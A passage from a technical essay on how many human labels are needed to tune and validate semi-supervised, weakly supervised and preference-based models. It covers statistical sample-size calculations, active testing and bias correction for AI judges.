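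These findings conflict with those of Oliver and colleagues less than they seem to. The two teams define a "realistic" validation set differently. The medical study allows one up to the size of the training set, while Oliver and colleagues use one a tenth the size of the training set. Oliver and colleagues also found that they could separate some methods with a validation set as large as the training set. The differences between methods were also larger in the medical study. MixMatch beat Mean Teacher by 14 points on PathMNIST, a gap that is easy to detect with a few hundred labels.

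TMED-2 is the medical dataset closest to the 2018 definition, with a validation set 14% of the size of its training set. Hardly any method beat the labeled-only baseline on it. The unlabeled ultrasound images include views outside the four labeled classes, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch was responsible, so the small validation set may not be the reason.

The medical study can't show how often an unlucky validation set would mislead a developer, the question the earlier study answered best. Huang and colleagues repeated every search five times with different random seeds but always used the same validation set, because further splits of the data would have taken too much computing time. They also fixed the confidence threshold at 0.95 for every method that had one, and searched over settings such as the learning rate and the weight given to unlabeled images. The study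 supports tuning those settings on a few hundred labels, but it didn't test whether a few hundred labels are enough to choose a threshold.

The number of labels needed also depends on the method. *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes an experiment in which models that classify every pixel were adapted to a new kind of image. The researchers chose settings with 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 or 100 labeled validation images. With too few, the results varied widely, but some methods were much less sensitive to their settings than others. An image with every pixel labeled holds far more information than a single class label, so these numbers don't apply directly to ordinary classification.

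### Getting more from 200 images

In response to the 2018 criticism, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *DMT*, used 200 validation images for CIFAR-10 instead of the usual 5,000. With 4,000 training labels, they used 4,200 labels in total rather than 9,000. Their method trains one model on pseudo-labels from another and gives less weight to images on which the two disagree.

On 200 images, one mistake changes the accuracy by half a percentage point, and two good settings may tie. Feng and colleagues broke such ties using the model's confidence. Each correctly classified image counts for the probability the model gave to the correct class, instead of a full point. Suppose two models each get 188 of the 200 images right, for an accuracy of 94%. If their average probabilities on those images are 0.97 and 0.95, their scores are 91.2% and 89.3%, and the developer picks the more confident one.

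The researchers found this score useful for comparing similar setups, such as a few values of one hyperparameter. It failed when they compared models trained with and without mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, because mixup changes how confident a model is. They give no figures for how often the score picked the better setting.

DMT reached 94.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 training labels and 91.51% with 1,000. The closest competing method, which Feng and colleagues reimplemented, reached 94.02% and 90.61%. So a team can get good results with a validation set of 200, at least on a familiar benchmark for which other researchers have already found sensible defaults. Feng and colleagues also limited the number of choices they had to make, for example by setting their method's two main hyperparameters to the same value.

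### Pretrained models and tuning without labels

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch, but developers now usually start with a large pretrained model. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with two such image models, CLIP and DINOv2. It tested four semi-supervised methods on six datasets, with two amounts of labeled data for each dataset.

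They chose settings without validation labels. For each candidate setting, they trained a model and computed seven scores from its outputs on unlabeled images. Several of the scores measure how well the model's predictions match the natural clusters in its internal representation of the images. They then ranked the settings on each score and chose the one with the best average rank. Its test accuracy was on average 2.6 points below that of the best setting in the search, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Individual scores were less dependable, and one of them did worse than a random choice, at 12 points below the best.

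This is encouraging, but the search was narrow. Zhang and colleagues tried only three learning rates for each semi-supervised method and left method-specific settings, which would include confidence thresholds, at their published defaults. *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (2023) describes a way to choose a pseudo-label threshold without labels, for simple linear classifiers. The rule picks the threshold that leaves unlabeled examples farthest, on average, from the model's decision boundary. Such a rule can fail when the model is confident but wrong.

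Under label-free tuning, the semi-supervised methods rarely beat training on the labeled images alone. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model in two ways that update only a small number of parameters, and the semi-supervised method had the higher average accuracy in only three of the 16 comparisons. With DINOv2 and a fine-tuning technique called LoRA, labeled-only training averaged 56.0%, while the four semi-supervised methods averaged between 47.6% and 50.2%. Labeled-only training may have had some advantage, because its search covered 24 combinations of settings, compared with three for the semi-supervised methods.

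Zhang and colleagues then built a method with no threshold to tune. They fine-tune several pretrained models on the labeled images, combine the models' predictions into a pseudo-label for each unlabeled image, and train a final model on all the pseudo-labels. Its average ranged from 60.5% to 61.5% across four combinations of pretrained model and fine-tuning technique, well above labeled-only training in each. This suggests that pretrained models can still learn from unlabeled data, and that developers can sometimes use more computing time to remove a threshold instead of using labels to tune it.

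### From images to preference labels

Well-tuned baselines and a full label count matter as much for reward models trained on pseudo-labels as they do for image classifiers. Small validation sets are also a problem for reward models, and probably a worse one, because measured accuracy is noisiest when the true accuracy is near 50%, and reward models make many more mistakes than a good digit classifier. On 100 random examples, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 2.4 points for a classifier that is right 94% of the time, and 4.3 points for a reward model that is right 75% of the time.

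The size of the gains doesn't carry over to language models, because they start out pretrained and a network that learns from only 4,000 images is a poor stand-in for them. The 2025 study is a closer match, although its models still classify images. Four of the five methods in the 2018 comparison also work by altering an image in ways that shouldn't change its class, and it is harder to alter a written response without affecting its quality. The self-training that He and colleagues use for reward models most resembles pseudo-labeling, which had the highest error of the five methods on both 2018 datasets and fell below the labeled-only baseline on three of the four medical datasets. These results are a reason to insist on a strong baseline when testing self-training on preference data, but they don't show that it will fail there.

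The experiment with mismatched classes has no exact equivalent in preference data either. An unlabeled photograph may show an animal that isn't among the possible answers, but in a pair of responses one is normally better. The closest parallel would be adding unlabeled pairs from a different subject, such as programming, to a small labeled set of medical ones. Only experiments on preference data can show how much harm that does.

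The scoring rule from DMT needs particular care with reward models. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but it raises the Bradley-Terry probability of every pair that the model ranks correctly. The doubled version would score better under the rule, even though both models make the same choices. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so a developer who used this rule to compare values of $\beta$ could end up selecting for confidence instead of quality.

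Default thresholds from image classification don't transfer easily. A model with no information about the right answer gives each option a probability of 0.1 when there are ten classes, but 0.5 when there are two responses. A threshold of 0.95 can therefore admit a very different share of the unlabeled data, with a different error rate. A developer can't determine from the image studies whether the 0.8 that He and colleagues used is too low.

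## How many labels it takes to choose a setting

A developer who suspects that a threshold of 0.8 is too low can train one reward model at 0.8 and another at 0.9, then compare their accuracy on held-out preference labels. The number of labels this takes depends mainly on how much the two models differ and on whether the developer wants proof that one is better or just a sensible choice.

### Measuring one model

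Oliver and colleagues got their figure of nearly 20,000 labels from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its true value. If a model's true error rate is $\mu$ and its error rate on $n$ random validation labels is $\hat\mu$, then

$$P(|\hat\mu-\mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence of landing within one point, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives $\ln(40)/(2\times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 labels. Because $\varepsilon$ is squared, landing within five points takes only about 740.

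The inequality holds for any error rate, so it gives a conservative estimate. A normal approximation, which uses the error rate, gives about 7,200 labels for a reward model that is wrong on 25% of pairs. That is still more than most small projects can afford. But someone choosing between two thresholds only needs to know which one gives the more accurate model, not how accurate each model is.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

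Suppose both reward models rank the same $n$ validation pairs. Each pair scores +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the accuracy gap, $\Delta$. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, the scores have variance $d-\Delta^2$, and the standard error of the measured gap is $\sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/n}$.

Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, meaning that a test at the 5% significance level would detect a real gap of the expected size four times out of five. For that, the gap has to be 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors wide. Squaring 2.802 gives 7.85, so

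$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

This is the sample size for McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes as the standard way to compare classifiers on the same data.

| Accuracy gap | Models disagree on 10% of pairs | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
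| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

Two models that are each right 75% of the time would disagree on 37.5% of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong, so they disagree less often and can be compared more precisely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires only that both models answer the same questions. Reward models that differ in a single threshold probably share most of their mistakes, so they may disagree on fewer than 20% of pairs.

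Preference data also lets the developer buy fewer labels. With only two possible answers, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the developer can find the disagreements before buying any labels. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes about its own comparisons that items both models get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. To look for a two-point gap, the developer could run both models on 3,900 unlabeled pairs and buy labels only for the 780 or so on which they disagree. The better model would be right on about 55% of those.

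Labeling only the pairs on which candidates disagree saves fewer labels when there are more candidates, because the developer has to label every pair on which they aren't unanimous. The developer also can't calculate any candidate's overall accuracy from these labels.

It doesn't help at all when people have to judge the models' own responses, as they may after DPO. Ignoring ties, each judgment favors one model or the other, so $d$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is the difference between their win rates. Detecting the difference takes about 780 judgments if people prefer the better model's response 55% of the time, and about 4,900 if they prefer it 52% of the time. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30%.

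All of these figures assume that the validation pairs are independent. Pairs built from the same prompt usually aren't, and UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt can form six pairs. Miller measured the effect of this kind of grouping in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, which would take about nine times as many questions to offset. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spread validation labels over as many prompts as possible.

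### Labels that are sometimes wrong

The calculation so far treats every label as correct. Suppose labelers flip a random share $\eta$ of them. Flipping a label on which the models disagree turns a +1 into a −1 or the reverse, so the measured gap shrinks from $\Delta$ to $(1-2\eta)\Delta$. The disagreement rate stays the same because the models' answers haven't changed. The number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, that factor is 4, and detecting a two-point gap at 20% disagreement takes about 15,700 labels instead of 3,900.

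An error rate of a quarter is toward the pessimistic end of what the available measurements suggest. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 relabeling, the new labels agreed with the original ones on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. If both rounds were equally noisy, each got 11% of objective labels and 14% of subjective ones wrong, and the developer needs 1.6 to 1.9 times as many labels as with error-free labeling. If the original labels were always right, all the mistakes were in the second round, and a developer using labels of that quality needs 2.6 to 3.7 times as many.

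Those are averages over all pairs, but only the noise on pairs where the models disagree affects the comparison. Those pairs are probably harder for people too, so the real penalty may be larger, including for a developer who uses the shortcut.

As long as unlabeled pairs are plentiful, it is better to use each new label on a new pair than to have three people label each pair and take the majority. If a quarter of individual labels were flipped, the comparison would take 4 times as many labels with one label per pair as it would with perfect labels. Taking the majority of three would reduce the error rate to about 16%, but the comparison would then take about 6.3 times as many labels, because each pair needs three.

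Neither approach helps when labelers share a bias. If most of them favor longer answers regardless of quality, a larger sample measures that preference more precisely.

### Ten settings and a lucky winner

One set of held-out preference labels can evaluate any number of reward models, so trying ten thresholds instead of two doesn't automatically require more validation labels. But it does create more chances for a false result, because ten settings make 45 possible comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 45, which raises the number of labels needed to detect a two-point gap from 3,900 to about 8,400. Public leaderboards have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, reanalyzes a public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not statistically significant after such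 a correction.

The winner's score is also too high. If all ten settings are equally good, their measured accuracies still differ by chance, and the developer picks the highest. The expected excess is approximately

$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten. At 20% disagreement, the winner will look 4.9 points better than it really is on 100 labels, 2.2 points better on 500, and 1.1 points better on 2,000. The excess is smaller if one setting really is much better than the others. It is also small on large test sets, which helps to explain why Fregonara and colleagues saw so little inflation on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 images.

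Requiring statistical significance doesn't remove the exaggeration. Suppose the true gap between two settings is two points and the developer has 500 labels. The standard error is also two points, so a measured gap must be at least 3.9 points to count as significant, which happens about 17% of the time. When the better setting wins by that much, the measured gap is at least 1.95 times the true one. Card and colleagues warn more generally that significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the real difference.

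### When a wrong choice is cheap

Most developers only need to pick a setting, though, not prove that it is better, and a wrong choice between two nearly equal settings makes almost no difference. Picking the higher scorer takes far fewer labels than a significance test. With a two-point gap and 20% disagreement, about 350 labels are enough to pick the better setting 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time the developer loses two points, for an average loss of 0.4 points.

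A larger gap between two settings makes choosing the wrong one worse but also less likely. With 100 labels, the average loss from choosing between two settings is at most about 0.8 points, whatever the gap. If one model is ten points less accurate than the other, a developer with 100 labels will identify the better one about 99% of the time. The best and worst DPO settings that Mahadik and colleagues found differed so much that about 15 judgments of their responses would usually be enough to tell which was better. A developer can therefore rule out the worst settings with a small sample and use any remaining labels to compare the others.

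I find this argument convincing for someone choosing among a few reasonable settings.

 

The choice of setting becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. If one of ten settings is better than nine equal ones, the average loss can reach about 2.3 points with 100 labels and about 1 point with 500. Query thresholds with equal accuracy can also require different numbers of labels. The developer can count the queries in each trial run and, when accuracy is tied, choose the threshold that led to fewer.

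A one-point difference is too small to matter to the developer, but a paper that claims a one-point gain has to show that the difference is real. That takes 15,700 test labels at 20% disagreement, and many benchmarks are too small. Card and colleagues estimated that the 1,725 examples in MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, were enough to reliably detect improvements of at least 1.62 points. The improvements that researchers had claimed on it averaged 0.63 points.

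A large test set would show whether the gain is real for the settings in the paper. But if the researchers chose those settings with thousands of validation labels, a user with 100 could lose more than a point by choosing worse settings, and the gain would disappear unless the baseline lost as much.

The same caution applies to claims that fewer labels give equal quality. On 500 test pairs with 20% disagreement, a comparison has 80% power only for gaps of about 5.6 points or more. A study of that size could easily find "no significant difference" between training on the full set and training on half of it, even if halving the set lowered the score by three points.

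### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also get more out of each validation label by choosing the pairs carefully. *Active Testing* proposes a way to do this without the bias that makes actively chosen training labels unsuitable for validation. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The method then draws examples at random, with higher probabilities for likely mistakes, and reweights the results:

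$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1+\left(\frac{p_m}{q_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of labels the developer can afford, $L_m$ is the loss on the $m$th example drawn (when measuring error, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer), and $q_m$ is the probability with which the method drew it. If all the examples not yet drawn were equally likely, that probability would be $p_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. Under ordinary random sampling $q_m$ equals $p_m$, so every weight $v_m$ is 1. An example that was more likely than average to be drawn gets a smaller weight.

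Suppose a pool of 1,000 pairs contains 200 hard ones, on which a reward model errs half the time, and 800 easy ones, on which it errs 5% of the time. The model's true error rate on the whole pool is 14%. If the method is four times as likely to draw any given hard pair as an easy one, half of a small sample will be hard, and the raw error rate will be 27.5%. Weighting each hard pair by about 0.4 and each easy one by about 1.6 brings the estimate back to 14%. Random sampling would need about 40% more labels to match the precision of this weighted estimate.

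In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100. But the surrogates in these experiments were trained on 50,000 labels, which a developer with few labels wouldn't have. The choice of surrogate also matters, since using one network's uncertainty to choose its test examples gave worse results than random sampling.

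In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation active testing needs, making it practical for language models. Their surrogate model learns from a few labeled examples in its prompt, needs no further training, and can be much smaller than the model being tested. Across four text classification tasks, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. Because squared error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, active testing would need roughly a third fewer labels to reach the same error.

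The exception was a set of movie reviews with many incorrect labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 examples on which the tested model had the highest loss and found that 75% had the wrong label. A good surrogate rarely selects a mislabeled example, because it predicts that the model will be right. When one is selected, it therefore has a large weight as well as a high loss. Preference labels are noisy too, so this is a serious concern when validating a reward model this way.

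Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the reweighted estimator did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. In their simpler replacement, a small model answers each question ten times, and the questions are grouped by how much those answers vary. The method then samples at random within each group, taking more from large groups and from those where the small model is less consistent. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels on four benchmarks, with an average of 22.9%.

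Liu and colleagues compared settings for that method on a benchmark whose answers were already known. Tuning probably adds few uncounted labels here, because performance hardly changed over a wide range. With one setting between 0.5 and 1, the squared error was 83.7% to 84.0% of random sampling's, and at 5 it was still only 87.6%.

All three studies estimate the performance of one fixed model at a time. Examples informative about one candidate may not be informative about the next, so their methods may save fewer labels in a search over ten settings. For comparing two reward models, labeling only the examples on which they disagree is simpler, and it saves more labels when they disagree on 20% of examples.

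### Correcting an AI judge

An AI judge can label thousands of validation pairs for a few dollars, but a judge that usually agrees with people can still pick the wrong setting. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart.

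Their simplest example applies directly to reward models. Suppose two reward models are right on every pair that the judge gets right, and on some others too. The more accurate of the two disagrees with the judge more often, so the judge gives it the lower score. Real judges don't usually reverse the ranking like this, but they have known biases, such as a preference for long responses, that could favor one DPO setting over another.

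A few human labels can correct the bias. The developer has the judge score a large sample of $N$ comparisons, and has people label a separate random sample of $n$ that the judge also scores. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\tilde s_i)$$

where $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ is the human one. For example, the judge might prefer a new setting to the default in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On 200 others, the judge prefers it 62% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge is seven points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 53%.

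The human sample limits how precise the correction can be. Dorner and colleagues show that, with random sampling, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, even with unlimited AI labels. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This factor is at most 2 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. The paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", refers to this bound.

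For preference pairs, the condition means the judge is no more accurate than the reward model it is checking. A strong judge may well be more accurate. If the judge is right on 85% of pairs and the reward model on 75%, a more general version of the bound allows a factor of up to 3.3, but the actual factor is only about 1.7 if their mistakes are unrelated.

When two settings are nearly equal, people's verdicts split almost evenly between them. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, its correlation with people's verdicts is $2A-1$, where $A$ is the rate at which it agrees with them.

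| Agreement between judge and people | Most that each human label can be worth |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 labels |
| 85% | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 5.3 labels |

Models used as judges on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench agreed with experts 85% of the time, according to Dorner and colleagues. At that rate, a developer would still need about 2,000 human labels to detect the two-point gap that takes 3,900 without a judge. In their experiments on MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge reduced the number of human labels needed by nearly half for some models, but never by a full half. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when a strong judge evaluates a much weaker model.

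A correction may hold for one model and not for another, which makes comparisons more fragile than single scores (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). A developer comparing settings may need a new correction sample for every candidate if people have to judge each candidate's own responses. Judges can also be inconsistent. In a robustness check in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge's chance of preferring a given item was between 20% and 80% on 43% of pairs, so a single stored verdict often didn't show how uncertain the judge was.

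*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) shows how active learning can undo a correction that was sound when the developer made it. A judge might overrate long answers to programming questions and underrate long answers to medical ones, so that the errors cancel on a representative sample. If the query strategy then selects mostly programming questions, the errors no longer cancel, and a reward model trained on the judge's labels learns to favor length.

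The method models human preferences and the judge's deviations from them together. It favors comparisons that are informative about human preferences even after accounting for the judge's bias, and prioritizes those most likely to change the final policy. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' responses, it reduced average regret (the loss from acting on an imperfect reward model) by 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignored the judge's bias when selecting pairs. The average covers 17 judges and 15 labeling budgets.

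The regret is a calculated proxy, so the result doesn't show how much better a fully trained language model would be. The method also uses earlier comparisons, labeled by both people and the judge, to learn how the judge deviates from people. Du and colleagues find that errors in this step can reverse the method's advantage. A developer starting on a new task would have to buy those human labels first, so they belong in the full label count.

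## Training on the validation labels, or doing without them

A developer who buys 500 human labels for validation could train on them instead. If that gives a better model, the method that needed them for validation isn't saving labels. Researchers have run this test on weak supervision, a family of methods that appears to need no human labels. Researchers in few-shot learning have removed the validation set to see how well developers can choose settings without one.

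### Rules in place of labelers

In weak supervision, people write rules that label examples automatically. For movie reviews, one rule might mark any review containing "beautiful" or "talented" as positive. Rules often conflict or fail to apply, so a majority vote or a statistical model combines them into one weak label per example. These labels are cheap but often wrong. On ChemProt, a dataset about how chemicals and proteins interact, a majority vote of the rules is right only 55% of the time. Preference labels from an AI judge are also cheap, plentiful and sometimes wrong.

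Stephan, Kougia and Roth (2022) describe a typical method in *SepLL*. It trains only on the output of the rules and never on clean labels, meaning correct labels assigned by people. But the researchers chose its settings from a grid of 288 combinations by comparing results on clean validation sets of 120 to 12,000 labels. They acknowledge that a developer with no clean labels couldn't have used early stopping. They followed the usual setup of WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision, which assumes that labeling a small validation set is affordable, although the largest of their sets was not small.

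Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested how much weak supervision depends on clean validation labels. They used eight English datasets from WRENCH: four for classifying texts, two for classifying relationships between things named in a text, and two for finding names in sentences. They compared five approaches, all built on the RoBERTa language model. The simplest fine-tunes the model on the weak labels. L2R and MLC use the clean validation labels during training to reweight or correct the weak ones. BOND and COSINE are forms of self-training. One of BOND's settings is a confidence threshold, for which the researchers considered six values between 0.1 and 0.9.

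They chose the settings in three ways: with clean validation labels, with validation labels produced by the same rules as the training labels, and at random. A method counted as useful only if it beat the weak labels themselves. With clean validation labels, all five approaches did. With weak validation labels, the approaches barely beat the rules and did no better than with random settings. (L2R and MLC can't run without validation data, so the random condition excludes them.)

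A weakly labeled validation set is a poor guide to when to stop training because its errors match those in the training data. A pretrained model fine-tuned on weak labels tends to learn the general pattern first and the labeling rules' mistakes later, so stopping at the right moment gives a model that is more accurate than its training labels. If the validation labels contain the same mistakes, the validation score can keep rising as the model learns them.

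The random condition is harsher than most developers would face. A threshold of 0.1 on a two-class task accepts every prediction, and few people would choose it. The experiment therefore shows that the methods need well-chosen settings, but not that they would fail with sensible defaults.

The methods also needed far fewer validation labels than the benchmark provides. Their performance usually leveled off at about 30 labels per class, or 200 sentences for the name-finding tasks. That is a modest amount of hidden labeling, but training on the same labels worked better than using them for validation.

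### Training on the same labels

Zhu and colleagues gave COSINE, one of the best methods, clean labels for validation, and fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on the same number of clean labels. The fine-tuned RoBERTa is an equal-label baseline, a simple method given as many labels as the method it is compared with uses in total. It used no separate validation labels. The researchers drew its settings at random from published ranges, used the same settings for every dataset, and trained for 6,000 steps without early stopping.

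COSINE won with fewer than five labels per class. With ten per class, fine-tuning with LoRA was ahead on three of the four text classification datasets. On the fourth, AGNews, a set of news articles, COSINE still led LoRA by about a point at 20 per class, although another fine-tuning technique beat COSINE. Fine-tuning needed 10 to 20 labels per class to overtake COSINE on the relationship datasets. On the name-finding datasets, it needed only 50 sentences for one but 400 for the other, OntoNotes, which has 18 kinds of name to find. Even 400 is only about 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences COSINE had.

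A developer can train on both weak and clean labels. Zhu and colleagues trained models on the weak labels first, using the clean ones for validation, and then continued training on those same clean labels. Each clean label still counts only once toward the labeling total. The simplest approach gained the most from this second stage, after which it matched or beat L2R and COSINE on every dataset. The more elaborate methods had mostly been compensating for the lack of clean training labels.

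Another team later repeated the experiment with the simplest approach, and the table shows that approach's accuracy on five of the datasets. The "weak" columns show results from runs that used the clean labels only for early stopping.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean only, 5 per class | Weak, 5 per class | Weak then clean, 5 per class | Clean only, 50 per class | Weak, 50 per class | Weak then clean, 50 per class |
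|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 76.9% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 2 | 76.7% | 84.3% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| IMDb | 2 | 63.0% | 81.9% | 79.4% | 86.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| TREC | 6 | 60.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% | 91.1% | 67.8% | 91.0% |
| ChemProt | 10 | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.3% | 70.7% | 58.3% | 73.7% |

Weak labels clearly help when there are five validation labels per class, but with 50 per class, a model trained without weak labels does at least as well on three of the five datasets. On TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, raising the number of validation labels from 30 to 300 improved the weakly supervised model by 1.6 points. A model trained on those 300 labels instead scored more than 23 points higher than the weakly supervised model.

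### A reply with harder tasks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replicated the result in *Stronger Than You Think* but disagreed with the conclusion. They argue that weak supervision looked poor because the benchmark tasks were too easy. Most have few classes of similar size and need no specialist knowledge, and some of the labeling rules were badly written. Their own benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has five text classification tasks with 9 to 77 classes. One task is to spot unfair clauses in terms of service, and a law student wrote its rules.

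The crossover point is the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with the better of two weakly supervised models. One model uses the clean labels only for early stopping, and the other also trains on them. On four of six older datasets, the crossover came before 200 labels. On two of the new tasks, sorting banking questions and sorting product reviews, it came after more than 1,000. On the terms-of-service task, it was not reached with the 200 labels available.

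| Task | Classes | Clean labels | Clean only | Weak then clean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (banking questions) | 77 | 250 | 57.1% | 75.2% | 18.1 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 500 | 75.2% | 82.2% | 7.0 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% | 1.6 |
| Amazon31 (product reviews) | 31 | 363 | 66.0% | 68.5% | 2.5 |
| Amazon31 | 31 | 5,805 | 79.0% | 79.2% | 0.2 |
| Claude9 (terms of service) | 9 | 50 | 16.5% | 34.5% | 18.0 |
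| Claude9 | 9 | 200 | 34.7% | 58.2% | 23.5 |

Claude9's figures are macro F1 scores, which give every class equal weight. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so plain accuracy is about 91% with or without the weak labels.

Weak labels can add little even when the crossover comes late. On Amazon31 they add only 2.5 points even at 363 clean labels. They add far more on Banking77 and Claude9, where the case for weak supervision is strong for anyone with a few hundred labels.

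The crossover counts leave out the labels used to write the rules. The researchers studied 250 labeled examples to write the rules for Amazon31. The Banking77 rules, which came from earlier work, also took 250, and the Claude9 rules took 24. With these included, the weakly supervised Banking77 model with 250 clean labels uses 500 labels in total and scores 75.2%, the same as a model trained on 500 clean labels. Weak supervision still has an advantage on Claude9, where it scores 34.5% with 74 labels in total, compared with 25.3% for a model that uses 100 labels only for training.

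This recount may be too strict. A developer could reuse the 250 examples for the final training, and each would then count once. Rules can also be reused on other tasks without collecting new labels to develop them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues applied an existing set of English rules to Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests by translating the requests into English. In both languages, the crossover came after more than 1,000 labels.

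### What decides between the two results

Part of the disagreement comes from how labels are counted. *Stronger Than You Think* describes the earlier finding as needing "only 50 ground-truth labels", but Zhu and colleagues counted labels per class. Ten per class is 20 labels for a two-class task and 770 for Banking77. A crossover after 1,000 labels on 77 classes means more than 13 per class, close to the earlier result. Amazon31's crossover is well beyond the earlier result, although the gain is tiny by then.

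Zhu and colleagues' main comparison used the clean labels only for validation, while the winning models in the 2025 benchmark also trained on them. So the benchmark's results are good evidence for using weak labels but, like Zhu and colleagues' results, they don't support reserving clean labels for validation.

A real difference between tasks remains. Li and Cai (2026) give a theoretical account of it for linear models in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the data, that combining weak sources with clean labels beats any method using the clean labels alone when two conditions hold: the clean labels are few relative to the complexity of what the model has to learn, and the best combination of weak sources captures most of the signal. A task with 77 classes is more likely to meet the first condition than a task with two, and well-written rules help meet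 the second. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues improved the rules for ChemProt, its crossover (measured by F1) rose from about 800 labels to 1,600.

The accuracy of weak labels isn't enough to predict how useful they are, because a model trained on them may filter out some kinds of error and inherit others. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the weak sources have the same average error in two situations, but the model trained on them has twice as much error in one as in the other. They also construct two situations with identical unlabeled data and identical weak labels, in which training on a given source helps in one and hurts in the other. A developer can't tell which situation they are in, however much unlabeled data they have. This fits the failure of weak validation labels in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, although the theorems don't strictly apply to fine-tuned language models, which aren't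 linear.

It also matters whether the model is pretrained. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) studies images with labels such as "not a truck", which are easy to collect but occasionally rule out the correct answer. It uses 2,000 clean labels to find those mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the corrected data reached about 92% accuracy, while one trained from scratch on the 2,000 clean labels reached about 72%. Pretraining on language lets RoBERTa learn a simple task from 20 labels, which an untrained network can't do. Besides choosing a setting, the clean labels in *CAVA* serve as reference examples for deciding which class each image belongs to, and a classifier fitted to them finds the mistakes equally well.

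For preference data, the closest comparison is a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels with human labels held back for validation, as in the first stage of the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline. An equal-label baseline would train on those human labels as well. It is hard to guess from these studies how many human labels that baseline would need to do better. Labeling a preference pair is a choice between two answers, like labeling a movie review positive or negative, but judging which of two long responses is better is much harder than recognizing a positive review. AI judges are also usually more accurate than keyword rules. Zhu and colleagues found that the second stage of training helped much less when over 70% of the clean labels matched the weak ones. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, most randomly chosen human labels would only duplicate the judge's.

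### Choosing settings with the training labels alone

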